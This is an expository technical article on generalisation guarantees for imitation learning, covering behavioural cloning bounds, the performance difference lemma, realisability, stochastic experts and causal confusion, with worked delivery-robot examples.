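# Generalisation guarantees for imitation learning with function approximation

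## What imitation learning is and what a guarantee promises

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which one agent (the learner) learns to act from records of another agent (the expert) that already acts well. The expert may be a person, a slow planning program or a larger neural network. The learner is never told which outcomes the expert was after or how much each was worth. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) includes several kinds of record in its definition, even sequences of states without the actions that caused them, but most of the theory concerns records that pair each state with the expert's action there. Driving and robot control are the classic applications. Training a language model on existing text also fits the definition, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats it as imitation learning, with the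 prompt plus the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action.

In any problem of realistic size, the learner will have to act in states that don't appear in the expert's recorded demonstrations. A generalisation guarantee is a theorem that, under certain assumptions, the learner's average score falls short of the expert's by at most a stated amount.

### The decision process

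A delivery robot in an office building makes 100 decisions per episode. At each decision, it is in some state x, which covers its position, its battery level, the parcels on board and whatever the camera shows. It takes an action a (forward, left, right or wait), earns a reward r(x, a) and enters a next state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, together with a distribution over starting states and the horizon H (the number of decisions, here 100), make up a Markov decision process.

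A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its return J is the expected total reward over an episode, and the reward range R is the largest total reward possible in an episode. R is 100 if the robot earns a point for every decision at which it is on schedule, and 1 if it earns only a single point at the end for delivering a parcel.

Two further quantities look ahead from the middle of an episode. The state value V is the expected reward still to come from a given state if the robot follows a given policy. The action value Q is the same expectation when the robot first takes a given action and only then follows the policy. Suppose the robot stands by the lift at decision 60, and the expert could expect 38 more points after taking the lift and 31 after taking the stairs. Those two numbers are the expert's action values. If the expert always takes the lift, the state value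 is 38. The Bellman equations tie V and Q together:

Qₕ(x, a) = r(x, a) + the average of Vₕ₊₁ over next states

Vₕ(x) = the average of Qₕ(x, a) over the policy's actions

Here h is the number of the decision, and V is zero once the last decision is past.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, state the aim of imitation learning in the form that most of the theory uses. With probability at least 1−δ,

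J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ ε.

The probability is over the random collection of the data. Suppose δ = 0.05 and ε = 2 in the 100-point version of the delivery task. If many engineers each collected fresh demonstrations and ran the same training, we would expect at least 95% of them to get a robot that averages within 2 points of the expert. Because the formula concerns averages, a robot can satisfy it and still fail badly in a rare episode. The formula also only compares the robot with the expert, so a robot that performs as poorly as a poor expert satisfies it. Finally, the size of ε is meaningful only relative to R. A gap of 1 point is a 1% loss when R is 100, but guarantees nothing when R is 1.

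### Three things "unseen" can mean

Writers use "unseen state" for three different situations, and a guarantee for one of them need not cover the others.

A fresh state is one the expert could easily have visited but did not visit in the recorded episodes, such as the usual corridor with a trolley parked in a new spot. Training and test states then come from the same distribution, so ordinary supervised learning theory applies. The guarantee requires enough demonstrations and a suitable class of policies.

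A drift state is one the learner reaches only through its own mistakes. For example, a robot might clip a door frame and end up facing the wall at an angle the expert never had. More recordings of the same expert barely help, because the expert does not go there. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns from a human driver that the best predictor of braking is having just braked, so when it brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking. Textbooks such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) call the mismatch between the states in training and the states in use covariate shift. A guarantee against drift has to limit how often the learner leaves the expert's states, or how much each departure worsens its performance.

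A changed-environment state appears when the building itself has changed, for example when the wheels slip on new flooring or a wing has been added since recording. Both returns in the formula now refer to the changed building, which generated none of the data. Demonstrations from the old building cannot make up for this, however many there are, so a guarantee needs some assumption about what the two buildings share. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give this as one reason to infer the expert's reward, which may still apply after a change that makes the expert's particular actions useless.

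All three appeared in one early project, ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN* (1988), trained it on 1,200 simulated road images. It generalised to fresh states, coming within two steering units of the right answer (out of 45) on about 90% of new simulated images. Pomerleau also warned in that paper that accurate driving would not be enough when the network was later trained on a human driver, because it would also need to see how to get back to the centre of the road after a mistake. To provide those examples, he used software, described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), that shifted each camera image sideways to make 14 more, as if the van had strayed by various amounts, and corrected the steering direction for each. Spencer and colleagues credit Pomerleau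 with first observing this kind of drift in imitation learning.

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes a network trained to drive in one direction along a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved erratically in the other, because it had come to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left.

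### Why a restricted class can answer where a table cannot

A lookup table stores one action for each state. If no demonstration visited a state, its entry stays blank, and the other entries give no information about it, because the data are equally consistent with an expert who would turn left there and one who would turn right. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to prove a lower bound. At a state it has never visited, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where any action leads, so it has to act arbitrarily. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the general version, the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that without further assumptions the number of examples must grow with the number of possible inputs. This makes learning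 without such assumptions impractical for any system with a camera. The later version of ALVINN took 960 pixels as input, which allows about 10²⁸⁹ possible images even with only two brightness levels per pixel.

The solution is to restrict which functions the learner can represent. Suppose the robot scores each action by a weighted sum of 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest wall, and uses the same 50 weights everywhere. A demonstration on the second floor changes the weights, so it also affects the robot's choices on the fourth floor. The set of functions the learner can represent is called the function class, and the amount of data the learner needs depends on the size of this class.

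A short argument shows why the logarithm of the size is what counts. Let the class Π contain finitely many deterministic policies, one of them the expert's own. Take one random state from each of n independent expert episodes and discard every policy that disagrees with the expert on any of them. A policy that disagrees on more than a fraction α of the expert's states survives with probability at most (1−α)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−αn). There are at most |Π| such bad policies, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |Π|·e^(−αn). Setting this equal to δ gives

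n = log(|Π|/δ) / α.

With a million policies, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 1,680 examples are enough. Squaring the number of policies, to a trillion, raises this only to about 3,060. Lookup tables with 10,000 states and four actions also form a finite class, with 4^10,000 members. The logarithm of that number is about 13,900, so the formula requires nearly 1.4 million examples, or about 140 per state.

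The argument assumes that the class contains the expert's policy. This assumption is called realisability, and a class that violates it is misspecified. If no candidate is perfect, the data may eventually eliminate all of them, so the learner has to compare error rates instead. According to Foster and Rakhlin, without further structure, the excess error then shrinks like √(log|Π|/n), compared with log|Π|/n in the realisable case. Ignoring constants, if log|Π| = 14, the learner needs 140,000 examples to come within 1% of the best policy in the class, compared with 1,400 under realisability.

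A policy class with continuous weights is infinite, so a covering number replaces |Π|. A cover at resolution η is a finite set of stand-ins such that, for every policy in the class, some stand-in gives each action at least e^(−η) times the probability that the policy gives it. One example is the class of policies whose action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of d features, with weights and features scaled to length at most 1. For this class, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) lays a fine grid over the weights and obtains a cover with at most (6/η)^d members. The logarithm of this bound is d·log(6/η), or about 320 for the robot's 50 features at η = 0.01. The data requirement therefore grows with the number of weights and does not depend on the number of states. The bound used in *Understanding Behavior Cloning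 with Action Quantization* (2026) replaces log|Π| with the logarithm of the cover's size, and adds 4η for the coarseness of the grid and a misspecification term that is zero under realisability.

These counts can be far higher than neural networks need. ALVINN's later network had 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, which gives 4,950 connections. At 32 bits each, the natural logarithm of the class size is about 110,000, so the elimination formula gives 11 million examples for 1% error. Pomerleau trained this network to drive from roughly 50 camera images, each expanded to 15. A class-size bound gives a number of examples that is enough for any expert in the class, but learning to drive on a particular road may take far fewer. Researchers are still studying why trained networks do so much better than their size suggests.

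### Realisable in what sense?

The realisability assumption has three versions, because a learner need not represent policies. Policy realisability assumes that the function class contains the expert's policy, value realisability that it contains the expert's action-value function, and reward realisability that it contains the reward function.

Representing an expert's policy can require a much richer function class than representing its action value. Suppose a robot can reach the mail room by two corridors that take equally long, and the human expert operating it chooses between them according to who is sitting at reception. A policy class must be able to represent that habit, but a value class need not, because the expert's action value is the same for both corridors. Viano and colleagues show that, for similar reasons, the expert's value is much easier to represent than its policy in several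 natural problems.

Reward realisability seems to be an even weaker assumption, and it can suffice for a single decision. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies questions with many acceptable answers, where each demonstration shows one of them. It assumes only that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to a small class, argues that this is strictly weaker than assuming a small class of experts, and gives a method whose data requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. With one decision, reward and action value are the same. Over longer horizons, action value also depends on the transition probabilities through the Bellman equation, and these may be arbitrarily complicated. Viano and colleagues prove that reward realisability alone is generally not enough when there is more than one decision.

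### What the learner may ask for

Guarantees also differ in the access they assume the learner has to the expert and the environment. In offline imitation, the learner has only a fixed set of recorded episodes. The standard method is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. In interactive imitation, the learner runs its own policy and asks what the expert would have done in the states the policy reaches. DAgger is the best-known example. In a third setting, the learner can practise in the environment or a simulator but gets no new advice from the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues study a related, idealised setting in which the learner knows the transition probabilities exactly. The learner does not see rewards in any of these settings.

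Recordings may already exist, but expert queries take up a person's time, and practice puts a half-trained robot in a corridor with people in it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) sums up earlier theory as showing that learners with access to an expert or a simulator can do better than learners with only recordings. Researchers disagree about how much better. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves that when the class contains the expert's policy, queries bring no improvement that holds for every such class.

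### The performance difference lemma

Nearly every guarantee has to turn mistakes about actions into lost reward. The tool is the performance difference lemma, which Viano and colleagues trace to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). Let V and Q be the expert's values, and let the learner run an episode through states x₁, x₂ and so on with actions a₁, a₂ and so on. Because V is zero after the last decision, the differences between successive values add up to the value at the start:

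V₁(x₁) = Σₕ [Vₕ(xₕ) − Vₕ₊₁(xₕ₊₁)].

Averaged over starting states, the left side is J(expert). Subtracting the learner's rewards from both sides and averaging over its episodes gives

J(expert) − J(learner) = E Σₕ [Vₕ(xₕ) − r(xₕ, aₕ) − Vₕ₊₁(xₕ₊₁)].

By the Bellman equation, the last two terms average to Qₕ(xₕ, aₕ), and so

J(expert) − J(learner) = E Σₕ [Vₕ(xₕ) − Qₕ(xₕ, aₕ)].

The gap in return between the expert and the learner is the sum, over the states the learner visits, of the return each of its actions would lose if the expert took over immediately afterwards. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) proves a version of this lemma for endless tasks with discounted rewards by averaging the Bellman equation over the states and actions that one of the policies visits. Both policies must act in the same environment. *Approximate Planning*, a set of course notes, gives separate versions for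 comparisons across environments.

With the roles of expert and learner swapped, the same gap is a sum over the states the expert visits. Each term is the learner's action value for the expert's action minus the learner's state value.

A delivery task with two decisions illustrates both. At a junction, the robot goes left to the lobby or right to the loading bay. In the lobby, it hands over the parcel and earns 10 points. In the bay, it can take the ramp, which leads to a late delivery worth 6 points, or the stairs, which earn nothing. The expert always goes left, but would take the ramp if it were in the bay. The learner goes right by mistake 10% of the time. It has no demonstration of the bay, so it picks the ramp or the stairs with equal probability and averages 3 points there. The expert's return is 10 and the learner's is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3, a gap of 0.7.

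| Accounting | First decision | Second decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's states, expert's values | 0.1 × (10 − 6) = 0.4 | 0.1 × (6 − 3) = 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Expert's states, learner's values | 10 − 9.3 = 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

If we measure mistakes with the expert's values, the coin toss in the bay counts as a separate mistake, and calculating the loss from it requires knowing what the expert would do in the bay, where it never goes. If we use the learner's values instead, the sum includes only states that the demonstrations cover, so recorded data are enough to estimate how often the learner makes a mistake. But each mistake at the junction now loses 7 points instead of 4, because the loss includes everything the learner does wrong afterwards. Recordings of the expert don't show those later mistakes, and without further assumptions a single mistake can lose the whole reward range R.

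## Bounding behavioural cloning when the learner can represent the expert

The oldest guarantee for behavioural cloning assumes the worst case, that every disagreement with the expert loses the whole reward range R. Newer guarantees keep that assumption but are much tighter because they count disagreements differently. Nearly all of them require policy realisability, and most also require a deterministic expert, meaning one that always takes the same action in a given state and time step.

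### Counting decision by decision

Let ε be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at a randomly chosen decision of an expert episode. The performance difference lemma, in the version with the expert's states and the learner's values, turns ε into lost reward. A decision where the two agree adds nothing to the gap, and a decision where they disagree adds at most R. An episode contains Hε disagreements on average, so

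J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ R·H·ε.

If each decision can earn up to one point, then R = H and the bound becomes H²ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed this quadratic growth and attributed it to errors that compound because the learner's actions determine which states it faces later.

The elimination argument shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, every surviving policy has ε ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n. For a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this limit is 1.7%. With H = 100, the bound on the gap is then 1.7R, which guarantees nothing because the gap can never exceed R.

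Neither step is loose by itself. For the conversion into reward, suppose the delivery robot drives along a raised walkway, earns a point per decision for staying on it, and falls off permanently the first time it departs from the expert's action. If it errs independently at each decision with probability ε, it makes its first error at decision t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and then loses the remaining H−t+1 points. Rajaraman and colleagues explain the H² factor by summing these expected losses over t. With ε = 0.1% and H = 100, the robot loses 4.9 points on average, and the bound is 10. Doubling the length of the episode raises the loss to 18.8 points, nearly four times as many. If the robot instead earns a single point for reaching the far end, it loses 0.095 points on average, and the bound is 0.1.

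The bound for the supervised learning step is also close to the best possible. In one example, each parcel carries one of 20 stickers, and the sticker determines which of two driving styles the expert uses for the whole episode. The class contains every assignment of styles to stickers, so it has 2²⁰ policies, or about a million. Nineteen of the stickers are rare, each appearing on one parcel in 1,000. After 1,000 demonstrations, each rare sticker has a 37% chance of never having appeared. If it hasn't, the robot can only guess its style, whatever learning method it uses. The resulting error rate is 19 × 0.001 × 0.37 × 0.5, or 0.35%. The formula gives 1.7%, about five times as high.

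But the two robots err in different patterns. The walkway robot's errors are spread across many episodes, so nearly 10% of its episodes contain one. The sticker robot errs in only 0.35% of its episodes, but gets every decision in them wrong. It therefore loses at most 0.35% of R, although the bound R·H·ε is 35% of R. Multiplying the two bounds together assumes a robot that combines the worst of both patterns.

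### What a lookup table costs

Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic growth involves one particular bad learner. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavioural cloning solves that example perfectly after a single demonstration, so the example doesn't show that H² growth is unavoidable. They settled whether it is unavoidable for lookup tables with a separate entry for each state at each decision.

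When the expert is deterministic, cloning copies the recorded action wherever it has one, so the learner can only err at blank entries. Suppose the expert is in a certain state at decision h with probability p. The entry stays blank after n demonstrations with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so it adds at most p(1−p)ⁿ to the expected error rate at that decision. Common states are almost never blank, and very rare states hardly matter even if they are. The worst case is p near 1/n, and even there the contribution is below 4/(9n). Adding up all |S| states gives an expected error rate of at most 4|S|/(9n). With one point per decision, the average gap is then of order

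|S|H²/n.

For a building with 500 states and 100 decisions per episode, bringing this bound down to 5 points out of 100, averaged over datasets, takes about 444,000 demonstrations. Getting the same guarantee with 95% confidence for the dataset actually collected takes about 1.5 million, using the constants in the paper's high-probability version. Neither figure depends on the number of actions, because one visit to a state shows what a deterministic expert does there.

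Rajaraman and colleagues also built a task on which no learner can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. It has |S|−2 rare states, each with probability 1/(n+1), one common state, and one dead end that gives no reward. The expert's action earns a point and draws a new state from the same distribution, while any other action leads to the dead end for the rest of the episode. At every decision, the learner has a roughly 0.37|S|/n chance of meeting a rare state that the data don't cover at that decision. It then has to guess, and a wrong guess loses all the remaining reward. For 500 states, four actions and 444,000 demonstrations, the guesses lose about 1.6 points on average, compared with the upper bound of 5. The same construction shows that the limit also applies to a learner that can query the expert during its own episodes.

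A dead end is an extreme assumption, since human drivers can usually steer back after a small mistake. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, therefore added an exit from the dead end, a single action that immediately corrects the mistake. The expert would know which action to take, but it never enters the dead end, so no recording shows the exit. If there are at least as many actions as decisions, a learner with only recordings has a constant chance of failing to find the exit, and the gap is again of order |S|H²/n even though the expert could recover.

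This construction is hard because the expert's table has a separate entry for each state at each decision. In the version with a permanent dead end, if the expert treated a state the same way at every decision, each demonstration would supply 100 draws from the state distribution for one table instead of one draw for each of 100 tables. The chance of never seeing a given rare state would fall from 37% to about e^(−100).

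### Linear experts and shared weights

The 2021 work by Rajaraman and colleagues shows the effect of sharing in a setting where the number of states can be infinite. Each action in each state has d features, and the expert takes the action with the highest weighted sum. This covers, for example, an optimal expert whose action values are linear in the features. If the weights may differ from one decision to the next, the learner fits H classifiers, one for each decision number, and the gap is at most of order

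H²·(d + log(1/δ))·log(n)/n.

If the same d weights apply throughout the episode, the H² in the bound falls to H. For the robot with 50 features, 100 decisions and 10,000 demonstrations, the bound (ignoring constants) is 4.9 points out of 100 with shared weights and 488 without.

The proof treats a whole episode as one example. The input is the sequence of H states, the correct answer is the sequence of H expert actions, and an answer with even one wrong action counts as wrong. Because the weights are shared across steps, the learner can score a sequence of actions by summing the features along the episode and applying the weights once. The highest-scoring sequence consists of the highest-scoring action at each state, so the learned policy still needs only the current state. Standard theory for linear classifiers then bounds the probability γ of a wrong sequence by a multiple of (d + log(1/δ))·log(n)/n.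 An episode without a wrong action loses no reward, and any other episode loses at most H, so the gap is at most Hγ. Since the bound on γ does not depend on H, the bound on the gap grows only linearly in H.

### Counting episode by episode

The same idea works for any finite class of deterministic policies. A policy with the walkway robot's scattered errors and a 1.7% error rate would disagree with the expert somewhere in 82% of episodes, so checking it against 1,000 complete demonstrations would almost certainly eliminate it. The classical argument could not rule out such policies because it used only one of the 100 states in each episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that remains after elimination on complete episodes disagrees with the expert in at most log(|Π|/δ)/n of all episodes. In the running example, that is 1.7% of episodes instead of 1.7% of decisions, so the gap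 is at most 0.017R.

Neural networks usually output probabilities, however, and training adjusts these gradually instead of ruling policies out. Foster, Block and Misra analyse this case in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Their learner minimises the log loss, the sum of −log π(a|x) over all recorded decisions, which is also the usual loss for training classifiers and language models. A policy that assigns probability 0.99 to each of the expert's actions assigns probability of about 0.37 to a sequence of 100 actions, so its loss is about 1 per episode. The loss is infinite if the policy assigns probability zero to any recorded action.

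Minimising the log loss amounts to choosing the policy that makes the recorded episodes most likely. The probability of an episode τ under a policy π is

P_π(τ) = P(x₁) · π(a₁|x₁) · P(x₂|x₁, a₁) · π(a₂|x₂) · …

The factors that describe the environment are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy the learner chooses, and the learner doesn't need to know them. Behavioural cloning with log loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation over whole episodes, even though the program processes decisions individually.

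The proof measures the difference between learner and expert by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over episodes:

D² = Σ (√P_π(τ) − √P_expert(τ))² = 2 − 2 Σ √(P_π(τ)·P_expert(τ)).

The sums run over all possible episodes. D² is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no episode in common.

To bound D², fix a policy π and let L be the ratio P_π(τ)/P_expert(τ) for a recorded episode. Averaged over the expert's episodes, √L equals Σ √(P_π·P_expert), which is 1 − D²/2. The demonstrations are independent, so the product of √L over all n of them has an average of (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds |Π|/δ times its average with probability at most δ/|Π|. Adding up these probabilities for the whole class shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, every policy in Π satisfies

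product of √L ≤ (|Π|/δ) · e^(−nD²/2).

The expert's own policy is in the class, and the learner chose the policy with the highest likelihood. The learner's product is therefore at least 1, and solving for D² gives

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The proof uses realisability only here. If the class does not contain the expert's policy, the learner's product may be far below 1, and the inequality no longer bounds D².

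The remaining step is to relate D² to reward. Let ρ be the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once in an episode. We get the same ρ whether we run the expert and sample the learner's action at each state, or run the learner and sample the expert's. The probability of an episode with no disagreement is a sum of products that include π(a|x) for both policies at every step, so swapping the policies doesn't change it. Informally, the two agents are in the same state until they first disagree, so it doesn't matter whose episode we use.

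In the delivery task with the lobby and the loading bay, the learner turns the wrong way in 10% of episodes. This gives 0.1 disagreements per episode on the expert's states, but 0.15 on the learner's states, because the learner also picks the stairs half the time when it reaches the bay. ρ is 10% in both cases because it counts episodes with a disagreement rather than individual errors. Recordings of the expert can therefore bound what happens in the learner's own episodes without the extra factor H that counting individual errors would require.

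When the expert is deterministic, any episode with a disagreement has probability zero under the expert. Its term in D² is then simply its probability under the learner. These terms add up to ρ, so ρ ≤ D². Episodes without a disagreement lose nothing and the others lose at most R, and therefore

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ R·ρ ≤ 2R log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Foster, Block and Misra state the theorem with looser constants, giving the bound 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n. The figures below are for a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations, H = 100 and δ = 0.05.

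| Bound | Formula | Gap at most | Demonstrations for a gap of 0.05R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision by decision, constants ignored | R·H·log(\|Π\|/δ)/n | 1.7R | 33,600 |
| Log loss, as published | 8R·log(2\|Π\|/δ)/n | 0.14R | 2,800 |
| Log loss, constants as derived above | 2R·log(\|Π\|/δ)/n | 0.034R | 670 |

The sticker class also has about a million policies. If the wrong driving style forfeits the whole reward, every learner loses about 0.0035R on this class on average, so no analysis could improve the last row by much more than a factor of ten.

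Training rarely finds the exact maximum of the likelihood. If it stops at a log loss that is c per episode higher than the expert's, the same derivation gives D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n + c. A deterministic expert has zero log loss, so c is the final training loss per episode. Small losses per decision can add up over a long episode. For example, a network that gives each of the expert's 100 actions a probability of 0.999 has a log loss of only about 0.001 per decision, but c ≈ 0.1, which alone adds about 0.1R to the bound.

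Once a policy is trained, held-out demonstrations can also bound its gap without using the class size. The test samples the learner's action at every recorded state in 1,000 held-out demonstrations. If no episode contains a disagreement, then ρ is at most log(1/0.05)/1,000, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence, and the gap is at most 0.003R. This requires a deterministic expert and an unchanged environment, but not realisability. However, the test counts harmless differences in full. A robot that waits one decision longer than the expert before each lift ride would fail in every episode with a lift ride, even if it delivered every parcel on time.

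For the same reason, the Hellinger argument fails when a deterministic expert's actions are real numbers. Two steering angles that differ by a millionth of a degree count as different actions, so D² can stay at its maximum even for a nearly perfect learner.

### Where the horizon comes back

H does not appear in the log-loss bound, but it can affect the bound through R and log|Π|. If the reward is one point per decision, the bound grows linearly with episode length. If the only reward is a single point on delivery, episodes ten times longer require no more demonstrations, provided that log|Π| stays the same.

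Whether log|Π| grows with the horizon H depends on whether decisions share parameters. If one set of weights handles every decision, the class is the same size at any horizon. If each decision has its own policy from a class Π₁, there are |Π₁|^H combinations, so log|Π| = H log|Π₁|. For the robot with 50 shared weights, the logarithm of the cover's size was about 320. With 50 separate weights for each decision, it would be about 32,000.

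This also explains why the log-loss theorem does not contradict the lower bound for lookup tables. A table with separate entries for each decision has log|Π| = H·|S|·log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. With R = H, the log-loss bound is then of order |S|H²·log|A|/n, which matches the rate of Rajaraman and colleagues except for the factor log|A|. A table that uses the same entries at every decision has log|Π| = |S|·log|A|, so its bound is linear in H. The quadratic growth in H is unavoidable for experts whose action in a given state can vary arbitrarily from one decision to the next. Few practical learners are built to imitate such an expert, since they typically apply the same network at every decision.

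Sharing weights across time steps is only safe if a single policy can represent the expert at every step. A policy that takes only the camera image as input cannot represent an expert that drives fast early in the shift and carefully near the end. Adding a clock to the state fixes this, but the policy class Π must then be rich enough to express how the behaviour changes over time, which increases log|Π|.

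### Experts that randomise

Human drivers and writers don't do the same thing every time. When the expert is stochastic, the maximum likelihood step still holds, so D² is still at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. But the step from D² to ρ fails. Even a learner that has copied the expert's probabilities perfectly will often sample a different action than the expert did, so a disagreement no longer shows that the learner has made an error.

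A general inequality can take its place. The difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event is at most D, the square root of D². This leads to

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ R·√(2 log(|Π|/δ)/n).

In the running example, the bound is 0.18R for a stochastic expert and 0.034R for a deterministic one. With ten times as many demonstrations, the deterministic bound falls by a factor of ten, to 0.0034R, but the stochastic bound falls only by a factor of about three, to 0.058R.

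The square root reflects how hard it is to detect a small bias. If the expert never takes the stairs and the learner takes them 1% of the time, D² for that choice is about 0.01, and a few hundred demonstrations are enough to rule out such a learner. If the expert takes the stairs 50% of the time and the learner 51%, the probabilities again differ by one percentage point, but D² is only 0.0001, and telling the two apart takes tens of thousands of demonstrations.

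Foster, Block and Misra sharpen this bound by replacing R with a measure of how much the expert's own randomness affects its return:

σ² = E Σₕ [Qₕ(xₕ, aₕ) − Vₕ(xₕ)]².

Q and V are the expert's values, and the average is over the expert's episodes. Ignoring constants, the gap is at most σ·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n), plus a term like the deterministic bound multiplied by log n. Since σ² is one part of the variance of a return that lies between 0 and R, σ is at most R/2. σ can be zero even for an expert that randomises a great deal. For the operator who chooses between two equally long corridors, every term in the sum is zero, so the gap shrinks at the faster rate of the second term. The slower 1/√n rate applies to experts that sometimes choose a worse action and sometimes a better one.

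Foster, Block and Misra prove that no algorithm can do better than order σ/√n for those experts. An example with a single decision shows why. Suppose one possible expert goes left 51.5% of the time in a building where only going left earns a point, and another goes left 48.5% of the time in a building where only going right earns a point. Both have an expected return of 0.515. The learner sees 1,000 choices and no rewards. The two experts would produce 515 and 485 left turns on average, but the count has a standard deviation of about 16. In about one dataset in six, the wrong expert's policy fits the data better, and a learner that chooses it falls 0.03 short of the true expert's return. With four times the data, the learner would confuse experts half as far apart equally often, and the shortfall would be half as large.

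Rajaraman and colleagues nevertheless obtain a gap of order |S|H²·log(n)/n for stochastic experts in the lookup-table setting, without any square root. Their learner copies the expert's recorded action frequencies in each state it has data for, and acts uniformly at random elsewhere. They show that its average return equals that of a simpler learner, which plays whatever the expert did in the first demonstration that visited the state. Averaged over datasets, the simpler learner is indistinguishable from the expert until it reaches a state without data, so only such states contribute to the gap.

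The conflict is only apparent, because the faster rate applies on average over datasets, while the lower bound concerns what can happen in a single dataset. In the example with two experts, a learner that copies frequencies goes left too often in some datasets and too rarely in others, and these errors cancel exactly in the average. They don't cancel within a single dataset, so the slower rate is the relevant one for an engineer who will collect one dataset and deploy one robot, unless there is reason to think that σ is small.

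### Does the horizon matter in practice?

Foster, Block and Misra also tested their prediction experimentally. In each test they used log loss to train neural networks to clone a trained expert network, varying the number of demonstrations and the episode length. The environments included Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for walking forward, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. In both, more demonstrations narrowed the gap, but for a given number of demonstrations the gap was largely independent of episode length, as the log-loss bound predicts when the reward range and policy class are fixed.

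The language test used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, with a transformer as the expert. A completed string is either correct or not, so the reward range doesn't change with length. The gap did grow with the length of the strings. Foster, Block and Misra attribute this to log|Π|, arguing that matching brackets over a longer string takes a more complex policy. Nobody can compute log|Π| directly for the policies a transformer learns, so they used the size of the trained networks' weights as a rough substitute, which also grew with length.

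These results are good evidence that errors in behavioural cloning do not normally compound quadratically, at least when a network learns from another network and can represent it well. They are weaker evidence for the theorem itself. A substitute for log|Π| that rises along with the gap is consistent with the explanation, but other properties of long strings could produce the same pattern. The bound for deterministic experts gives no guarantee for Walker2d, whose actions are real-valued joint torques, so the flat curves there need further explanation.

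## When the learner cannot represent the expert

The log-loss guarantee holds only if the class contains the expert's policy. If it doesn't, more demonstrations don't restore the guarantee.

Misspecification has several common causes. A small language model trained to copy a large one may have too few weights to reproduce the large model's probabilities. The expert may also see more than the learner. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human driver who understands hand gestures at a junction that the car's software can't recognise. Or the learner may lack the expert's memory. A policy that sees only the current camera image can't copy an operator who remembers that the lift was broken ten minutes ago.

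When the learner lacks information, giving it more inputs, such as a record of recent states and actions, sometimes makes it perform worse.

### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded actions very well. On the road, however, the light only comes on once the network has already braked, so the network doesn't brake for pedestrians. The same network with the dashboard masked out drives well.

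To test whether extra information can make a learner perform worse, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the learner's inputs in several simulated tasks. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. In the video game Pong, the networks with the extra input predicted better than those without it, but scored lower when they played. de Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game GTA V. A network that saw the car's past positions had a lower held-out prediction error than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989), but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs.

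Spencer and colleagues blame these failures on limited data or a restricted policy class, which leave the learner with some errors, and on feedback, which makes those errors repeat. They don't see causality as the real problem, because in the simulated tasks the learner sees everything that influences the expert. A correct policy therefore exists that ignores the extra input, and unlimited data covering every state would single it out. The simulated results partly fit this account. On some tasks the networks with the extra input caught up after many more demonstrations, but on others they never did.

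Both sides agree that unlimited data does not help if the expert acts on information the learner can't see. Suppose an operator hears over the radio which of two corridors is blocked, and steers a delivery robot down the other one for all 100 decisions of an episode. The learner can't hear the radio, but it remembers its last action. After the first decision, repeating the last action always matches the recordings, so the learner errs only on half of the first decisions, or 0.5% of all decisions. When it drives by itself, it enters the blocked corridor in half of its episodes and keeps pushing forward. It could recover by turning round at the barrier, but it has no example of this because the operator never went there.

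*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) attributes this failure to the learner treating its own past actions as evidence about the hidden fact, as though the informed expert had chosen them. In its experiments, learners that trained on their own episodes could handle hidden information if they had access to the history, while learners that trained only on recordings could do so only for some settings of the problem.

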